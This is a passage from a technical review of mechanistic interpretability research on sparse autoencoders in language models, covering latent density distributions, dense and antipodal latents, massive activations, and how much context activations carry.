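where $p_r$ is the density at rank $r$. On a rank-frequency plot, a power law is a straight line with slope $-a$.

### A million features under Zipf's law

Suppose that a model has a million features and that the feature of rank $r$ has density $0.5/r$. The average number active per token is then

$$\sum_{r=1}^{1{,}000{,}000}\frac{0.5}{r}\approx 7.2$$

| Density | Number of features | Average number active per token |
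|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 5 | 1.1 |
| 1% to 10% | 45 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 450 | 1.1 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 4,500 | 1.2 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 45,000 | 1.2 |
| 0.0001% to 0.001% | 450,000 | 1.2 |
| Below 0.0001% | 500,000 | 0.3 |

Each tenfold drop in density brings ten times as many features, so every full tenfold range of density contributes about the same amount of activity. The 100 most common features account for 36% of all activity, and the rarest feature fires once in two million tokens. A histogram of log density would rise towards the rarer features and then stop abruptly.

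A toy model with a single $S$ and the same average of 7.2 active features per token would give every feature a density of 0.00072%, or one token in 139,000, so its histogram would be a single spike. Under Zipf's law, 93% of the features fire less often than that, and a few fire tens of thousands of times more often.

Even so, the $\sqrt{k/d}$ estimate of interference is the same in both cases, but different features collide. If features are independent, the two most common ones are both active on 12.5% of tokens, while two features from the middle of the ranking coincide about once in a trillion tokens. With a single $S$, every pair would coincide about once in 19 billion tokens. Two rare features can therefore have almost the same direction with practically no simultaneous interference, while common features are better kept apart because they are often active together. Density itself hardly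 limits superposition here, since only the most common feature is above one-third density, the level below which sharing a dimension was beneficial in the two-feature example.

### The first density histograms

Anthropic's early work on SAEs used density histograms as a rough check on whether training had gone well. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. Many of their histograms had two peaks. In one histogram, the peaks were near densities of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$, though the second may have been two merged peaks, near $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. Almost all the latents in the denser group were interpretable, but almost none were in the rarer group, which they named the ultralow density cluster.

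Bricken and colleagues concluded that the cluster was probably an artefact of SAE training and not a property of the transformer, and longer training did eliminate more of these latents. But in a replication printed with the paper, more than half of the latents had densities below $10^{-4}$, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, so 95% of them fired together on one input. The direction reappeared with different random seeds, which suggests that it was something real in the model. A single rare event can evidently show up in a histogram as many separate rare latents.

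The rest of the histograms supported the idea that features vary widely in density. Larger dictionaries contained more interpretable latents and rarer ones, with no sign that new latents were running out.

Even the interpretable latents have somewhat uncertain densities, because density depends on the activation level that counts as firing. In the one-layer transformer, one latent responded mainly to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which this latent was above zero, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. Counting every nonzero value as firing adds a good deal of unrelated text to the latent's density, and a higher threshold would remove most of it.

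### Later dictionaries and unused latents

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. All three had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. In the three SAEs, 2%, 35% and 65% of latents respectively were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million live latents, and these were active on at most 0.003% of tokens on average.

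Dead latents can't be shown on a logarithmic plot, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how much text the researchers use. If a latent has density $p$ and fires independently from token to token, the probability that it never fires on $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$. On 10 million tokens, the chance of missing a latent is less than 1% if it fires once in two million tokens, but about 90% if it fires once in a hundred million. Some of the dead latents in the largest dictionary may therefore be very rare ones that happened not to fire on the sample.

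How often latents fire depends on dictionary size. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that edit text to activate a chosen latent, sorted latents by density (the share of tokens on which they fire) and used different cut-offs for two public collections of SAEs. In Gemma Scope, made for Gemma 2, low density meant below 0.1% and high density above 0.5%. In Llama Scope, whose dictionaries are larger, the cut-offs were 0.012% and 0.061%. A latent that fires on 0.08% of tokens would therefore count as low-density in Gemma Scope and high-density in Llama Scope. The benchmark excluded latents above 2% or below 0.001% because they were hard to interpret.

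### Is it a power law?

Several researchers have fitted power laws to latent densities. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained three TopK SAEs of different sizes on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so its average density on any text is $k$ divided by the number of latents. This average was 0.39% for all three SAEs, and only the spread around it is an empirical result. The fitted slopes were between −1.00 and −1.20, close to Zipf's law, with an $R^2$ between 0.868 and 0.887. The rarest latents fell well below the fitted line.

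Those $R^2$ values are weaker support for a power law than they seem. Sorting the latents guarantees a falling curve, and a straight line fits almost any falling curve fairly well. The obvious alternative is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of density follows a bell curve. If a large set of densities were exactly log-normal, a straight line fitted to all the points of its rank-frequency plot would have an $R^2$ of about 0.82, however wide the distribution. An exact power law would give an $R^2$ of 1, and the reported values are closer to 0.82.

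The shortfall among the rarest latents supports the same conclusion. On a histogram, the shortfall appears as bars that grow towards the left and then shrink, forming a peak like those in the histograms of Bricken and colleagues. The sample of 100,000 tokens could be part of the reason, even though the rarest latent in the largest dictionary should have fired about 33 times, enough to measure, if the dictionary followed Zipf's law exactly. A latent for an unusual topic may fire many times in one passage and never in the next thousand, and the sample covers only a few hundred passages.

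Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, obtained a closer fit to publicly released SAEs by adding an offset $\beta$:

$$p_r \propto \frac{1}{(r+\beta)^{a}}$$

The $R^2$ was 0.982 overall and 0.996 for ranks 100 to 20,000. On activations of the size used in GPT-2, the exponent $a$ was about 1.0 and the offset about 6.8.

Some flattening of this kind is unavoidable, since no density can exceed 1. If 32 out of 32,768 latents are active per token, Zipf's law without an offset would require the most common latent to have a density of 2.9. With an offset of 6.8, its density is 0.49. For the same reason, the $0.5/r$ example cannot match an SAE with hundreds of active latents. Even if its top feature fired on every token, a million features would give an average of only 14.4 active features per token. Dictionaries with a larger L0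 need many more latents near the top of the density range. The next section discusses what those latents represent.

Here too, the rarest latents fell below the fitted curve. Ayonrinde attributes this to training. A latent that fires rarely receives few updates, so it becomes less useful and fires even less, until it dies. If that is right, the shortfall is evidence about SAEs more than about language models. But the shortfall could also reflect the underlying features, if their firing frequencies are log-normal. No published fit seems to have compared a log-normal with the fitted curve on a language model's latents, though this would be fairly easy.

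We would learn little about how the model works even from a convincing power law. *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (2014) argues that the law tends to appear whenever a hidden variable mixes data with very different frequencies, and that even randomly generated words follow it. A corpus that mixes topics, languages and computer code has many such variables. For the theory of superposition, it matters more that densities vary by several orders of magnitude, which they do under either a power law or a log-normal.

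### Zipf-like latents in retrieval models

The same pattern appears in neural retrieval models, which turn queries and documents into vectors for comparison. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on these models, with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token. They then used the latents in place of words in BM25, a common search-ranking formula that gives extra weight to query words found in few documents. Across MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the latents approximately followed Zipf's law, with a group of extremely common latents at the top and a flatter curve below it than the one for words.

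This supports the idea that densities are unequal, but only some of it applies to language models in general. BM25 uses the number of documents that contain a term, whereas activation density is measured over tokens. A latent that fires independently on 1% of tokens will appear in about 63% of 100-token passages, and one that fires on 10% will appear in nearly all of them. Counting by document therefore makes the top of the curve flatter than counting by token would.

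Retrieval training may also affect the latents. The same method ranked documents poorly with BERT, a general-purpose language model without this training, averaging 0.245 compared with 0.47 to 0.53 for the retrieval models. This shows that the latents carry different information, but not that their frequencies differ. SPLADE, a retrieval model whose training explicitly encourages sparse output, provides more direct evidence that training can change frequencies. Its terms included no equivalent of very common words such as "the", so even a model trained on language doesn't necessarily produce a Zipf-like curve.

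### The same latent in different corpora

A latent's density depends on the text used to measure it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) measured the densities of latents separately in 15 languages, using SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, a small multilingual model from Meta. Out of about two million latents across all the layers, 540 fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text samples in one language, while firing less than half as often in every other language.

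All 540 latents are dense in their own language, but a mixed corpus can make them look rare. For example, a latent that fires on 20% of Thai tokens and on nothing else has a density of 1.3% in an equal mixture of 15 languages. In a corpus that is 0.1% Thai, its density is 0.02%, so an SAE study that uses mostly English text would class it as quite sparse.

A feature's density in the training data determines how much the model gains from giving the feature its own direction, because the training loss is an average over that data. Interference depends on the feature's density in the text the model is processing. Someone who writes to the model in Thai activates a feature on every fifth token, and that feature interferes just as often with any rare feature that overlaps with it.

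### How common must a concept be to get a latent?

Templeton and colleagues found that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained common concepts and lacked rare ones. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt and noted the five most active latents on the final token. Claude 3 Sonnet described what each of these latents responded to, and a human judged whether the concept was central to any of the descriptions. They estimated how common each concept was by counting occurrences of its name in a sample resembling the training data. This can overcount concepts whose names have other meanings, such as the element lead.

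Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, with a similar cut-off in all four categories. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live latents made the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincide. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

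Zipf's law is a simple explanation for the overlapping curves, if a dictionary with $N$ latents contains the $N$ most common features. Under a power law, the rarest of these features has a density proportional to $N^{-a}$, which is proportional to $1/N$ when $a = 1$. The overlap is therefore some evidence for an exponent near 1, but it doesn't determine the exponent precisely. The number of live latents varied by a factor of only about 11, so an exponent of 1.2 would have shifted the curves by a factor of just 1.6.

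Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* why an SAE should favor common features. In their simplest model, every feature has strength 1 when active. A missing feature adds an error of 1 each time it occurs, while a feature with its own latent adds only a small sparsity penalty $\lambda$. Giving feature $i$ a latent therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the best dictionary of size $N$ covers the $N$ most common features. In the $0.5/r$ example, a dictionary with 100,000 latents would lack 900,000 of the million features but miss only 16% of the activity. Each tenfold increase in size recovers the same 1.15 active features per token, so the gain per added latent shrinks as the dictionary grows.

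This ordering can fail when a feature has more than one dimension, because an SAE may use many latents to cover different parts of it. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because adding latents for the most common feature kept helping. They don't settle whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial features that varied in strength as well as direction, extra latents soon stopped helping.

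This possibility affects how to interpret every density plot described above. If an SAE divides a feature with a density of 10% among 100 latents that fire at different times, the histogram will show 100 latents at 0.1% instead of one at 10%. In a synthetic experiment with Zipf-distributed clusters of data, *Position* (2025) found that a cluster twice as common received about 2.5 times as many latents. More frequent latents were also more likely to reappear when the SAE was trained again from a different starting point, so the rare end of a density plot depends most on the particular training run.

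### Which features earn a direction in the model?

A concept that has no latent may still have a direction in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The model may represent the rest with directions that the SAE missed or with combinations of broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The frequency threshold is therefore a property of the SAE and only indirect evidence about the model.

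A similar tradeoff applies to the language model, however. In the power-law toy model of Guo and colleagues, rare features were the last to get a direction. A rare feature that greatly improves a prediction each time it occurs may still be more useful than a common one that barely improves predictions.

Interference also puts rare features at a disadvantage. If 50 other features are active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, an absent feature passes the earlier threshold of 0.5, causing a false alarm, about once in 2,900 tokens. A feature with 1% density would have about one false alarm for every 29 real occurrences. A feature that fires once in two million tokens would have nearly 700 false alarms for each real occurrence, making its reading almost useless. A higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also miss the feature's weaker occurrences.

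## Are some features active on most tokens?

An SAE's dense latents are those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They are few, but they account for much of the activity. A hundred latents that fire on 20% of tokens add 20 to the L0, as much as 20,000 latents that fire on 0.1%. If dense latents correspond to real features, those features are much less sparse than the toy models assume. But dense latents might also be artifacts of SAE training that reflect nothing in the language model. This second view was common for some time, partly because dense latents are often hard to interpret.

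### Penalising high density

The case for removing dense latents comes from a Google DeepMind note, "Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs" (by Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, in a 2025 collection of research notes by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues). The note attributes part of the problem to the training objective. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a latent's value if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The usual training penalty is proportional to the L0, which equals the sum of the latents' densities $p_i$. A single latent that fires on half of all tokens therefore adds as much to the penalty as fifty latents that each fire on 1%, so the penalty does not specifically discourage dense latents that help reconstruction.

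The three researchers added a term that grows with the square of the density. Up to a constant factor, the new penalty is

$$\sum_i\left(p_i+\frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the density at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With $p_0 = 0.1$, for example, one latent at 50% density costs 3.0, five latents at 10% cost 1.0 in total, and fifty latents at 1% cost 0.55. The ordinary penalty would be 0.5 in all three cases.

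They tested this on SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated the dense latents and left the rest of the density histogram almost unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

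To measure interpretability, they had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples, then use the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other text. Each latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. A plain average of these scores showed no clear benefit from the penalty. They preferred to weight each latent by its density, because a plain average can hide a few low-scoring latents that account for most of the activations. If 100 out of 10,000 latents fire on 30% of tokens and score 0, while the rest fire on 0.2% and score 0.8, the plain average is 0.79 but the weighted average is only 0.32.

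By the weighted measure, the penalised SAEs usually did better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs did best at low L0. As L0 rose beyond a certain point, the penalised SAEs became more interpretable, while the others became less so. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

They were also unsure whether removing dense latents is a good idea. The penalty might just split an uninterpretable dense latent into several rarer ones that are also uninterpretable, and some dense latents might represent something real. A reader's comment on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* suggests that dense latents could be the axes of a subspace that the model uses all the time. Splitting them would then make the SAE a less accurate description of the model, even if its interpretability score improved.

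### Removing the dense directions

A more direct test is to remove the directions of the dense latents from the activations and see whether a new SAE learns dense latents anyway. Sun, Stolfo, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained a TopK SAE, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, set the activations' components in that subspace to zero, and trained a second SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the procedure with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

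With both dictionary sizes, the SAE trained after removing the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original SAE or the control. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, this second SAE should have learned a new set. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, whereas the ultralow-density latents in Anthropic's early SAEs became fewer with more training.

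The control shows that removing an arbitrary group of directions does not have this effect. The control matched the dense set in number of latents, but latents that fire often probably carry more variance. We can conclude that dense latents come from particular directions in the activations, but not that each direction is a single feature. For example, a latent that responds to 100 independent sparse features, each with a density of 0.2%, fires on 18% of tokens. Removing its direction would remove a dense latent even though there was no dense feature.

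### Two latents for one direction

The geometry of dense latents gives a clue to what many of them do. A latent cannot be negative, so it can represent only one side of a direction, and a quantity that takes both signs needs two latents pointing opposite ways. Sun and colleagues looked for such antipodal pairs by comparing the encoder vectors $e_i$ and decoder vectors $d_i$ of all latents. Each latent's score is

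$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\bigl[\cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)\bigr]$$

If both vectors of latent $j$ point nearly opposite to those of latent $i$, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those with densities above 30%. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 small, at an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

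A simple example shows how such a pair could arise. Let $z$ be the coordinate of the activations along a direction $u$, and suppose it is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One latent has decoder direction $u$ and outputs $z$ when $z$ exceeds a threshold. The other has decoder direction $-u$ and outputs $-z$ when $-z$ exceeds the same threshold.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Density of each latent | Tokens on which neither fires | Share of the variance of $z$ reconstructed |
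|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 68% | 80% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 80% | 65% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 95% | 26% |

The coordinate is the same in every row and is almost never zero. Even with a threshold of zero, neither latent fires on more than half of the tokens, although together they fire on all of them. Measuring the density of each latent separately can therefore miss a direction that the model uses on every token.

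The example also shows how a penalty could remove dense latents with little increase in reconstruction error, even if the signal behind them is real. With a threshold slightly above 1.28, neither latent counts as dense, but the pair still reconstructs almost 65% of the variance of $z$. If $z$ carried 1% of the total variance of the activations, raising the threshold from 0 to this level would increase the reconstruction error by only 0.35% of the total variance. The small increase in error that Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith measured is therefore weak evidence that dense latents are artefacts.

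*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, conjectures instead that opposing latents are symptoms of "optimization failure", with one latent cancelling out spurious activations of the other. But cancellation requires both latents to fire on the same token. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), an earlier workshop version of the work by Sun and colleagues, most dense latents have an opposite partner with which they never fire. This favours the idea that such a pair represents a single signed quantity, at least in the SAEs the workshop paper examined. OpenAI's conjecture could still be right for some pairs in its own SAEs.

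The workshop paper also compared SAEs trained from different random starting points. The dense latents spanned the same subspace each time, but the individual latents differed. We should expect this if the subspace contains several coordinates like $z$. If two coordinates are independent Gaussians with equal variance, rotating the axes by any angle gives another pair with the same properties. Four latents on the rotated axes reconstruct the activations as well as four on the original axes, with the same L0, so training doesn't favor either set of axes. So even if the subspace is real, a particular dense latent may be an arbitrary mixture of the quantities that the model represents in it.

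Dense latents are also unusually similar in direction to the SAE's bias vector, which the decoder adds to every reconstruction. This is plausibly because the activations have a large average component whose strength varies between tokens. The bias can supply the average, and a pair of latents can represent deviations above and below it.

### Six kinds of dense latent

To find out what dense latents represent, Sun and colleagues studied the Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the dense latents into six classes, with an automated test for each.

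| Class | What the latents represent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4, positive or negative |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text | Over 75% of changes caused by steering go the right way |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores | Score above 0.2 for alignment with ten such directions |
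| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUC above 0.75 |
| PCA | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

There is fairly direct evidence that some dense latents track position. Sun and colleagues took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, projected the activations onto each dense latent's decoder direction, and compared the results with each token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. The position latents were clearly distinct from the others. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Adding artificial line breaks did not affect one paragraph latent, which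 suggests that it tracks real paragraphs and not just newline characters. Some latents may mix sentence and paragraph position, since full stops and newlines often occur together. Every token has a position, so a position feature has no natural inactive state.

Context-binding latents occur in the middle layers and fire on long stretches of text, but the topic they seem to represent changes from one text to another. An antipodal pair of latents at layer 12 appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses such a direction as a register to keep track of which of the current text's ideas is active.

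They tested this by steering, or changing the activations while the model writes. They gave the model a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of the pair fired. The model then continued the passage three times, once normally and once with steering towards each latent. To steer, they removed the pair's component from the last token's activations and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its strength in that passage. Another language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or marked the case as unclear.

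For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of changes in the judgement went the intended way, compared with the roughly half expected if steering had no effect. For the eleven pairs the paper lists as most successful, the judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared continuations with phrases from the same passage, and 53% to 80% when the phrases came from other passages. The first result is good evidence that these directions affect what the model writes. The second supports the register interpretation, but less strongly, because phrases from the same passage share its topic and are easier to match with a continuation whatever the latent represents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the directions could instead stand for general properties too abstract for people to recognise.

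Nullspace latents are the clearest example of latents whose function is hard to see in text. The unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every next token, and nullspace latents align with directions that barely affect these scores. At layer 25, about 40% of the dense latents aligned with the ten directions that affect the scores least, compared with 0.4% of all latents.

Such a direction can still affect the output through normalisation. Before computing the scores, the model divides the residual stream by its size. A large component in a weak direction therefore shrinks the other components, which brings the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. Sun and colleagues removed one antipodal pair and found that prediction entropy, a measure of uncertainty, fell. When they held the normalisation factor fixed, the effect was much smaller, as expected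 if it came mostly through normalisation. Other nullspace latents had little or no effect on entropy.

These latents are also hard to interpret from the tokens they fire on, which weakens the argument from interpretability scores. A score based on examples of text will be low for a latent that regulates confidence, even if the latent accurately represents something the model computes.

Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens with the same first letter. The layer 25 SAE has 114 of them, and the 21 that are dense make up 20% of its dense latents. Letter frequency alone doesn't explain their density. Far more English words begin with T than with U, but the T latent fires on 16% of tokens and the U latent on 11%. Alphabet latents seem to adjust the chances of a letter in many contexts where the next word begins with something else. Narrower versions fire rarely, and one for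 tokens that begin with "br" fires on 0.6% of tokens.

Meaningful-word latents, mostly in early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in". Sun and colleagues measured how well a word's class predicts whether a latent fires, using about 200,000 tokens labelled by part of speech. The AUC was about 0.8 for many latents. Because both the prediction and the outcome are yes or no, an AUC of 0.8 means the prediction is right 80% of the time, averaged equally over tokens where the latent fires and tokens where it does not. The match is far from perfect, but meaningful words make up so much of ordinary text that any feature for them would have to be dense.

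The last class is a single antipodal pair of latents that reconstructs most of the first principal component. The pair appears whatever the SAE's size or L0, but nobody has a good interpretation of it. Sun and colleagues found that most other dense latents lie largely outside even the top five components, so dense latents are not just a copy of PCA inside the SAE. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, had suggested a broader link between dense latents and the principal directions of variance.

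The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, like the latent with 100 features in the earlier example, but they have no reliable way to tell such mixtures from genuine dense features. They chose the cut-offs for their tests for illustration. The classification covers only one language model, with one dictionary size and sparsity setting per layer.

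### Evidence from other methods

Anthropic also found interpretable dense features using a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing activations. In "Interpretable dense features", a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson examined the ten densest features of a transcoder with 30 million features. They had plausible interpretations for six, including content words, newlines, commas, and places where a sentence might end. Because they had expected such a large dictionary to split dense features into rarer ones, they suspected that all ten of these remaining dense features have some interpretable role.

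The transcoder's dense features did not form antipodal pairs. The two most opposite in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for possible endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This is compatible with the results for SAEs, because a pair of SAE latents encodes both sides of a coordinate, while transcoder features describe changes that the model makes, which need not have exact opposites. It suggests that antipodal pairs are partly a product of how SAEs encode signed quantities.

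Position signals appear in other models too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the two densest latents for GPT-2 small tracked position in the text and were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens.

Researchers can find very large activations without training an SAE, but these aren't evidence that some features are active on most tokens, because they occur in every text on only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines individual values in the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, a few values reach the hundreds or thousands, compared with a median magnitude of about 0.2. They always occur in the same two dimensions, and only on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. In a text of 4,096 tokens, that is a density of about 0.05%.

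Massive activations also carry hardly any information about the text. The largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of only 141 across texts. Replacing them with their averages changed accuracy on five benchmarks only from 68.95% to 68.94%, while setting them to zero reduced it to 36.75%. In effect, the model uses them as constants. Later tokens direct much of their attention to the tokens that hold these values, so the constants affect processing throughout the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports similar behavior in Qwen3-4B, where the whole residual-stream vector of such a token keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers.

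Outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the residual stream that are large on many tokens, are closer to what the name "dense feature" suggests. Sun, Chen and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier if its magnitude is above 6.0 on more than 6% of tokens, in more than a quarter of the layers and in more than 90 out of 100 texts. Llama 2 7B has 10 such dimensions and the 13B version has 25, none of which contain massive activations. So some directions have large values on many tokens, but a single coordinate need not correspond to a feature, and part of a large value may be a constant. The position and entropy results are better evidence of dense features because they connect a direction to something that varies and, for entropy, to an effect on the output.

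### What a dense direction costs

The two-feature example of superposition shows why a dense feature is poorly suited to sharing a dimension with a rare one. If the rare feature is present with probability $p$ and the dense one, independently, with probability $q$, sharing a dimension gives an expected error of $2pq$, while dropping the rare feature gives $p$. Sharing reduces the error only when $q$ is below one half. A signed coordinate like $z$ is even less suited to sharing, since it uses both sides of the dimension and leaves neither free for another feature.

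Dense features can also interfere with features in other directions. If a dense coordinate has mean zero and root-mean-square strength $a$, and its direction overlaps randomly with another feature's direction, it adds a variance of $a^2/d$ to that feature's reading on every token. This is as much as $a^2$ active features of strength 1 would add. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 50 active sparse features cause interference with a standard deviation of 0.15. Adding 50 dense coordinates of strength 3 would raise it to 0.47, close to the threshold of 0.5 used earlier to decide whether a feature is present.

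The model can avoid nearly all of this interference by reserving dimensions for the dense coordinates. Reserving 50 leaves 2,254 for the sparse features, whose interference stays at about 0.15. The toy models treat their dense features in much the same way. The constant part of a dense feature doesn't need its own dimension because a bias can subtract it from every reading, so only the feature's variation causes interference.

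The number of dense directions therefore matters more than whether any exist. At layer 25, 21 alphabet latents make up 20% of the SAE's dense latents, so there are about 105 dense latents. The last two layers have more of them than the middle layers. These 105 latents span at most 105 dimensions, or 4.6% of the residual stream, and about half as many if they all form pairs. Reserving 105 dimensions for them would increase interference among sparse features by only about 2.4%. This estimate is too low if many dense directions are hidden among latents with densities below 10%, or if the SAE misses them.

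If the register interpretation is right, some dense directions might let a model track the current topic with fewer permanent directions. The same context-binding direction could stand for a casino in one text and for healthcare in another, but later layers would then have to use the rest of the context to determine what it means. The toy models cannot represent this arrangement because each of their features has the same direction on every input.

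## Do features stay active across whole passages?

Context-binding latents fire on long stretches of text, while alphabet latents switch on and off from word to word. Activation density can't distinguish these patterns because it is an average over tokens. Suppose one feature fires at random on 5% of tokens, and another fires on every token of one document in twenty and nowhere else. Both have a density of 5%. But when the random feature is active on one token, it still has only a 5% chance of being active on the next, while the document-level feature has an almost 100% chance.

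This makes no difference in the toy models, which reconstruct each input separately, so reordering the inputs doesn't change the loss. But in a language model, timing affects how errors are distributed. When the random feature interferes with an overlapping one, it disturbs scattered tokens, and a later layer that averages over many tokens can remove most of the error. The document-level feature disturbs every token of a document in the same way, so averaging doesn't remove the error.

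Long-lasting features can also accumulate. Suppose that each token switches on ten features. Nine last for that token only, and the tenth lasts for 100 tokens on average, with the same chance of ending at every token. The first token of a text then has 10 active features, the hundredth has about 72 and the five-hundredth about 108. By the $\sqrt{k/d}$ estimate, the standard deviation of interference in Gemma 2 2B rises from 0.07 at the first token to 0.22 at the five-hundredth. If the long-lasting features never switched off, 509 would be active at token 500, and the standard deviation would be 0.47.

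If features stay active across a passage, a text can add few per token and still have many active at once. A transformer doesn't have to accumulate features this way, since its attention layers can look up earlier tokens when needed. How much context each token's activations carry has to be measured.

### How much context do activations carry?

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on text from the Pile, a large public collection of English documents. They began with the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position $t$. They took activations at the same position in many different texts, scaled them to unit length, and calculated

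$$d_{\text{eff}}(t)=\frac{1}{\text{average of }(x_t\cdot x_t')^2}$$

where $x_t$ and $x_t'$ come from two different texts. If the activations spread evenly over $k$ orthogonal directions, the result is $k$. In both models, it rose steadily with position. As a control, they shuffled the positions within each text, which makes all positions statistically alike, and the dimension became nearly constant. They concluded that activations become "denser" through a text, so that explaining them takes more concepts.

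The growth in intrinsic dimension seems real, but it doesn't show that more features are active on each token. If every activation contained exactly one feature, chosen at random from 50 orthogonal ones at the start of a text and from 500 later on, the intrinsic dimension would rise from 50 to 500 while the number of active features stayed at one. Later activations may just differ more between texts, because each text's subject has become clearer by then.

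The formula is also sensitive to any component that all activations share, because it doesn't subtract their average. If the shared component makes up 20% of the squared length and the rest spreads evenly over 200 dimensions, the formula gives about 23. If the shared component makes up only 10%, the formula gives about 71, although the part that varies between texts still has 200 dimensions.

Lubana and colleagues also measured autocorrelation as the cosine similarity between a token's activations and those of tokens 5 to 20 positions earlier. The similarities changed with position, so the activations are non-stationary (their statistics depend on position in the text).

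They measured how much of the variance in the current activation is explained by context, meaning the share that lies in the subspace spanned by the preceding tokens' activations. With 500 preceding tokens, this share was up to 80%.

That figure overstates persistence. In Gemma 2 2B, 500 vectors can span 22% of the dimensions, so even unrelated vectors would explain about 22% of the variance if the variance were spread evenly across dimensions. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which raises this baseline. The test also can't distinguish between the two features with 5% density. The one that fires at random will have fired on about 25 of the previous 500 tokens, so its direction also contributes to the subspace, even though the feature never persists.

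In a more demanding control from the same paper, a learned attention layer had to rebuild each activation from earlier ones alone. The layer could use the current activation to choose which earlier tokens to draw on, but it could not fit a new combination of 500 vectors for each activation. It explained 29% of the variance on stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text. Context clearly matters, but these figures are well below 80%.

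### A penalty that ignores order

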